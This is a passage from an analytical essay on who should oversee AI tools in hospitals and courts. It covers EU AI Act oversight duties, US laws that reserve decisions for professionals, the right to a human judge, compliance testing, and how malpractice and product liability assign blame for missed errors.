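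Time is a more basic limit. At a hospital with 4,000 outputs, reading 1,100 scans for labels takes about 92 hours a month. A hybrid who did this alone would have little time left to investigate anything, even with only one tool to monitor. At a clinic with 300 outputs a month, labelling every one takes 25 hours, so a radiologist with one day a week for the role could just about do the labelling and keep the charts.

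She would have three problems that two specialists wouldn't. If she labels scans that she also reported, she will tend to repeat her own mistakes. When she is on holiday, the clinic loses both kinds of oversight. And the monitoring work that makes her good at overseeing the tool takes days away from reading patients' scans, so her skill as a radiologist could slowly decline.

Relying on a single hybrid is therefore reasonable only where there would otherwise be no one, as in a small clinic with one or two low-risk tools. Even there, someone outside should label a sample of her cases and cover her absences. Several clinics could share a statistician for this, which would also let them pool their results. A clinic that can't arrange outside help should not rely on her alone for a tool that can cause serious harm.

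A medium-sized hospital would do better with radiologists who review cases and a part-time monitor, perhaps shared with neighbouring hospitals. One of the radiologists could be trained to explain the clinical concerns to the monitor and the monitor's findings to colleagues. In a large hospital or a national court system with dozens of tools, this is a separate job, and a hybrid is most valuable there. For example, she can tell the statistician that a rise in missed thin bleeds matters more than a fall in false alarms, and explain to the radiologists why six cases are not yet enough to conclude that the new scanner is the cause.

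## Whom the law appoints and who answers for missed errors

The law can limit whom a hospital appoints to oversee AI. EU law leaves the choice largely to the hospital, while several American laws reserve particular decisions for doctors or other licensed professionals. If an overseer misses an error, liability law determines who pays, and judges and legislators developed most of that law before anyone used AI in a clinic.

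### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic AI and many systems that assist courts or assess benefit claims. Article 14 requires the provider, the body that develops or markets the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must also enable overseers to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The table shows how these relate to the roles in the CT example.

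| What overseers must be able to do | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation and detect anomalies | Safety officer for patterns, radiologist for a strange output on one scan |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Radiologist, with figures from the safety officer on how often she follows wrong outputs |
| Interpret the output correctly | Radiologist |
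| Disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular situation | Radiologist |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Whoever the hospital authorises, such as the clinical lead |

Nobody in the CT example could do all five well. Article 14 refers to overseers in the plural, so a hospital can probably divide the list among several people.

Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the hospital, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The hospital must also monitor the system's operation, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious risk. A hospital that relied only on radiologists checking single scans would struggle to meet the monitoring duty. The Act therefore requires both case review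 and some aggregate monitoring, but it doesn't specify which kind of person should do either.

Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, examined what must be overseen, when, and by whom under the European Commission's original proposal. Of these, the final Act is least specific about who must oversee. It names no profession and does not define "necessary competence". One of its recitals, which guide interpretation, mentions "an adequate level of AI literacy" but no professional licence. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital could appoint a radiologist, a nurse or a statistician, provided it could defend the choice. This freedom lets the hospital match the overseer to the risk, but also lets it pick the cheapest person and call them competent.

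The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to confirm a match lets through only 4% of false matches but rejects 19% of true ones. That is sensible when a false match could lead to an arrest. However, EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities where it considers the requirement disproportionate, even though these authorities' mistakes can deprive people of their freedom. The Act also doesn't require the two checkers to be experts in comparing faces.

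### Later deadlines and softer training duties

None of these duties binds hospitals or courts yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Under the new dates in A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assist courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Hospitals may need the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act in an EU study cited in *The EU AI Act* by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026).

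The Omnibus could also narrow Article 14 for medical AI. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit some of the Act's requirements because product law already gives equal or better protection. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so hospitals will keep the duty to appoint competent overseers whatever it decides. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* found that the Medical Device Regulation contains little on human oversight, so the Commission would struggle to call the Regulation's protection equivalent.

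The Omnibus has already weakened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission had wanted to drop the direct duty, but Parliament objected, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The change matters less for overseers than for other staff, because Article 26 will still require overseers to have the necessary competence and training. A hospital could comply with the literacy rule by offering its radiologists a course, even if half of them failed it, but it could not assign oversight to those who lacked the necessary competence.

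The delay was partly to allow time to prepare the necessary standards, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A European standard on human oversight is still a draft, and its German listing, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), set 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comments. The draft mainly addresses organisations that put AI on the market or into service and covers no particular sector, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026). It is therefore unlikely to settle whether the person overseeing a CT tool must be able to read a CT scan.

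### Rules that reserve decisions for professionals

Congress's exemption from US medical device rules for decision-support software, described earlier, applies only if a health professional can evaluate the software's recommendations. It doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the CT tool remains a regulated device. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

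The change is partly reasonable, since forcing a developer to invent a second option would help nobody. But it weakens a safeguard against doctors accepting whatever the software suggests.

American states have concentrated on decisions that can deprive patients of care. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, not an AI tool, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers must also periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes, but the law lets them choose who does the review.

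An Arizona law in force since July 2026 deals more directly with the practice ProPublica reported at Cigna. An insurer's medical director must individually review a denial based on medical necessity, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This makes signing denials in batches unlawful, though a regulator would still need evidence, such as timestamps, to prove it happened.

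These laws assign doctors to the decisions where an error would hurt the patient. Software that wrongly approves a scan usually costs the insurer money, but a wrong denial may leave the patient without the scan. The autonomous eye-screening system described earlier has the opposite arrangement, because specialists see the patients it refers and nobody checks those it wrongly clears.

Illinois went further in 2025 by reserving therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administration and some supporting tasks, but AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. It may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law protects people from untested chatbots sold as therapists. But it is open to Price's objection to mandatory specialists, because it doesn't help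 people who can't find or afford a therapist.

Data protection law requires human involvement but doesn't specify the person's profession. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if the effects are legal or similarly significant. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented, but even then people can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. European regulators add in their guidance that the human must have the authority and competence to change the result.

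Having a token human involved does not stop a decision from counting as automated, and the decision may occur earlier than the organisation thinks. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A benefits agency whose caseworkers nearly always follow a risk score could face the same argument.

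Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read the GDPR as requiring a person to take part in the decision, while they interpret the AI Act as requiring someone who can correct the process from outside. On that reading, an agency can comply with one law and break the other. If a caseworker genuinely decides every claim, the agency could satisfy the GDPR but might still have nobody prepared to oversee the system. An analyst who monitors all the scores and can suspend the software might provide that oversight, but the decisions remain solely automated if no caseworker considers the individual claims.

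### The claim to a human judge

In court, the argument for a domain expert depends on more than error rates. The UN's special rapporteur on judicial independence, Satterthwaite (2025), examined AI in judicial systems in *Independence of judges and lawyers*. According to Scoop's *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use*, she holds that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe similarly said in 2021 that judges should not delegate even part of a decision to an AI tool.

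No treaty explicitly states a right to be judged by a human. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal, and its drafters in 1950 had no reason to add that the judge must be human. In *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* (The Right to Be Judged by a Human), Farooqui argues that the requirement is implicit and that lawmakers should now make it explicit. He draws on Marcin Górski's argument that an AI can't be independent in the way a judge is, because its builders still control it. He also draws on Zou and Lefley, who base the right on dignity, which they think includes being heard by a person who can understand what is at stake. Paar (2026) argues that accommodating AI judges would require radically rethinking the judiciary's role in a democracy.

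The argument from independence seems the weaker of the two. Human judges also depend on others for appointment and salary, but constitutional safeguards protect them from pressure. A court might build comparable safeguards around software, for instance by barring the government from changing it. The argument from dignity would apply even to a perfectly independent and accurate machine. It is a reason to have a human listen to the defendant, but it has little bearing on whether that human can detect a badly calibrated risk score.

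Farooqui's version of the right would let a human judge either make the final decision or oversee it, so a judge could mostly approve what the software proposes. Courts have already tried to limit such reliance. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing, provided the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. Nobody can easily tell from a judgment whether the score determined the sentence, because a judge who relied on it can still list other reasons.

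People seem to care about having a human involved. In two experiments reported in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Decisions by an algorithm alone seemed less fair to them than human decisions, and adding the human reviewer removed at least part of the difference. This is a benefit if litigants accept rulings more readily, but it is also a risk, because a judge who approves every recommendation would look much the same to them. In-Mind reports more generally that there is strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI, but limited evidence that it reduces the risks.

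A right to a human judge therefore doesn't make judges sufficient overseers. *Judges-in-the-loop* (2026) examined judges' skills, motivations and biases and concluded that overseeing high-risk decision-support systems is too big a task for them alone. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) proposes dedicated oversight bodies, because judges may lack full control over the systems they use. Such a body could employ analysts to compare scores with outcomes. Who employs them matters, because analysts working for a justice ministry that wanted fewer people released could influence thousands of bail decisions by moving one threshold. Satterthwaite wants the judiciary itself to be responsible for adopting any technology that could affect judges' decisions, and wants judges to be able to consult technologists.

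### Testing compliance

Once the AI Act's duties apply, auditors will need a way to tell whether a hospital's oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. With a checklist, an auditor might confirm that the overseer has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and that the system has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether the overseers noticed bad outputs and intervened correctly.

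A checklist takes few resources and can reveal some serious faults, such as a stop button that isn't connected to anything. It is much worse at showing whether the overseer will notice a reason to press the button. The doctors in the Pakistani trial would have passed a check on training, yet their diagnoses were worse when the AI was wrong. Langer and colleagues add that an auditor could extend the list almost indefinitely, with items such as the overseer's skills and maximum shift length, without knowing which items matter.

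Experiments measure what the law is supposed to achieve, but they take a lot of work. Suppose a radiologist catches 12 of 20 planted errors. Her catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so she might be poor or very good at catching errors. If she catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. To keep the error rate at 5%, the hospital would have to mix those 100 errors with 1,900 correct outputs. Reviewing all 2,000 at two minutes each would take her about 67 hours. The hospital could save time by making half the outputs wrong, but the result might then be a poor guide to how well she catches errors on an ordinary day.

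A test result may also not hold over time or in other settings. Langer and colleagues ask whether an organisation should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. They also note that small businesses may lack the resources to run the test, and that some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer to score an overseer against.

They suggest combining the approaches, for example by starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the results are unclear. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. It would be safer to use checklists to check overseers' powers and access, which an auditor can verify directly, and experiments to test how well overseers detect errors. Hospitals that use the same tool could share an experiment and then run smaller local tests to see whether their own staff perform similarly.

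*Human oversight done right*, a policy brief on the original proposal, recommended that the law acknowledge that people often can't judge an algorithm's recommendations. It also called for empirical tests of whether human oversight was suitable. The final Article 14 mentions automation bias, but neither it nor Article 26 sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, organisations could justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible.

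### Malpractice and the doctor's choice

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice usually has to show that the care fell below the standard expected of a competent colleague and caused the harm. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen apply this test to a doctor who receives AI advice. Suppose a tool recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. If the doctor follows the advice and the patient is harmed, she may be liable because she departed from standard care. If she gives the standard dose and the patient would have done better on the high one, she is probably not liable. The law therefore encourages her to use AI to confirm what she would have done anyway, which wastes much of its value. This could change if following a well-tested tool became standard care.

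Jurors may not reason exactly as this analysis suggests. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose, after which the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had followed its advice. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not improve their judgement of her in the same way. Participants seem to have valued both standard care and agreement with the AI, and a doctor who overrode the AI to give standard care offered only the first.

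An experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in 2025, is even closer to the CT example. They asked 1,334 US adults to consider a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too and 56% if the radiologist had not used AI. In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient if the AI had found the cancer and 64% if it hadn't.

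If real jurors behave like this, a radiologist has a strong legal reason to act on the AI's alerts, even ones she believes are false. Patients most need an independent reader to catch what the AI misses, but she has much less legal reason to search for those errors because a miss shared with the AI looks more excusable.

Information about the AI's error rate partly corrected this. In the brain bleed case, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from 73% to about 49% when they also learned how often the AI's alerts were false. A radiologist who had good reason to dismiss an alert could therefore use a technical monitor's figures in her defence, but only if the hospital had measured its false alarm rate.

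These participants read short descriptions, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, and most real malpractice claims never reach a jury. The experiments are better evidence of what doctors have reason to fear than of how trials end. But fear alone may change how doctors act, as with the endocrinologist who had to choose between an unnecessary biopsy and an override she might regret.

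### Claims against the developer

Patients in the EU will soon have a stronger claim against the companies that make AI tools. Member states must adopt the revised Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026, and it will cover products that reach the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link where the patient shows that it is likely. The developer can also be liable for defects caused by later updates under its control.

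The directive also stops a developer from reducing its liability by blaming a doctor. If a defective tool misses a bleed and the radiologist negligently misses it too, the patient can still claim full compensation from the developer. American law often protects manufacturers more. In most states, a company that makes prescription drugs or devices can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is expected to tell the patient what they need to know. Keeping a doctor involved can therefore give an American developer some legal protection even if the doctor prevents few errors.

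Proving a defect will still be difficult. A tool that is right 95% of the time is not defective just because it was wrong about one patient, since nobody can expect perfection. A claimant would have a better case if the tool missed 20% of bleeds on one type of scanner and the developer had promised it would miss only 5%. That evidence comes from monitoring the tool across many patients. The directive lets courts order a developer to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible, but a hospital that never monitored its tool will have little evidence of its own to add.

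The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so an applicant who loses a benefit because of a faulty score generally can't use it. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

American judges are immune from claims for damages over their rulings, even careless ones, and European countries also protect their judges in various ways. A defendant whom a judge wrongly detains based on a risk score can appeal and may be able to claim compensation from the state, but can rarely make the judge pay. When lawyers say that a judge is accountable, they mostly mean that she must hear both sides, give reasons in public and accept correction by a higher court. Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal uses AI to check his draft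 judgments for inconsistencies, but said that judges take full personal responsibility for rulings bearing their names, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*. His responsibility is easy to accept because he writes the judgment first and can verify each inconsistency the AI flags, whereas a judge can't verify a risk score's forecast in that way.

### Responsibility and control

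In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people near an automated system can be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The term compares them to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her examples is the accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve had stuck open and was draining coolant from the reactor, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close. The operators misread the situation and made the serious mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling. Much of the later blame fell on them, although the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

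The Uber crash in Arizona fits the pattern too. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but the way Uber had staffed and supervised its test cars made it predictable that some driver would eventually stop paying attention.

Elish's argument rests on case studies, which don't show how often this happens. In Bernstein's experiment, participants blamed the radiologist slightly less when the AI had made the same mistake, which suggests that a nearby human doesn't always absorb more blame. The argument is most convincing when an organisation knows in advance that its overseers will miss errors. If a hospital's own tests show that radiologists on its schedule catch 60% of the CT tool's errors, it can expect them to miss the rest however conscientious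 they are, so it would be unfair to treat each miss as a personal failure by whoever signed the report.

Defenders of professional oversight can reply that someone has to answer to the patient, and that licensed professionals have the most to lose. A doctor can lose her licence and livelihood, she usually has insurance that can pay a claim, and the patient knows who she is. A safety officer is typically an unlicensed employee whom the patient never meets, and a committee can spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels it. Gaube and colleagues found this risk in hiring, even with only two designated overseers.

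These are good reasons to have a named person, but not to choose a doctor for every oversight job. Lawmakers can attach qualifications and duties to technical posts, as the EU has done for people who monitor the safety of medicines. Organisations can also answer for failures. A patient can often sue a hospital for its employees' negligence. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, deployers that breach them could also face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt and colleagues. Member states decide how far such fines apply to public bodies, so a public hospital or court may face less pressure.

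Making a doctor answer for errors she can't detect also makes patients less safe. She follows the tool more often to avoid blame, and she may hesitate to report that she almost missed one of its errors, because the report could become evidence against her. The safety officer then receives fewer warnings, and the managers who set the doctor's workload have less reason to change it. Sterz and colleagues' view that responsibility requires knowledge and power is therefore useful as practical advice as well as moral theory.

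It would be fairer to hold the radiologist responsible for errors that a competent colleague would have caught in the time available. The hospital should answer for giving her too little time, for failing to monitor the tool and for ignoring what she or the safety officer reported. The developer should answer for defects and for misleading claims about accuracy. Within the hospital, the safety officer should answer for neglecting his charts or withholding a warning, but not for a committee's refusal to act on one he gave.

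Some patients would still have nobody to sue, because a good tool and a competent radiologist can both miss a faint bleed without anyone being at fault. Sweden and New Zealand compensate many injuries from medical treatment without requiring patients to prove negligence. A similar scheme could pay for more of the harm from missed AI errors, and doctors would have less reason to hide what went wrong. It would not by itself make anyone fix the tool, so regulators would still have to penalise hospitals and developers that ignored known faults.
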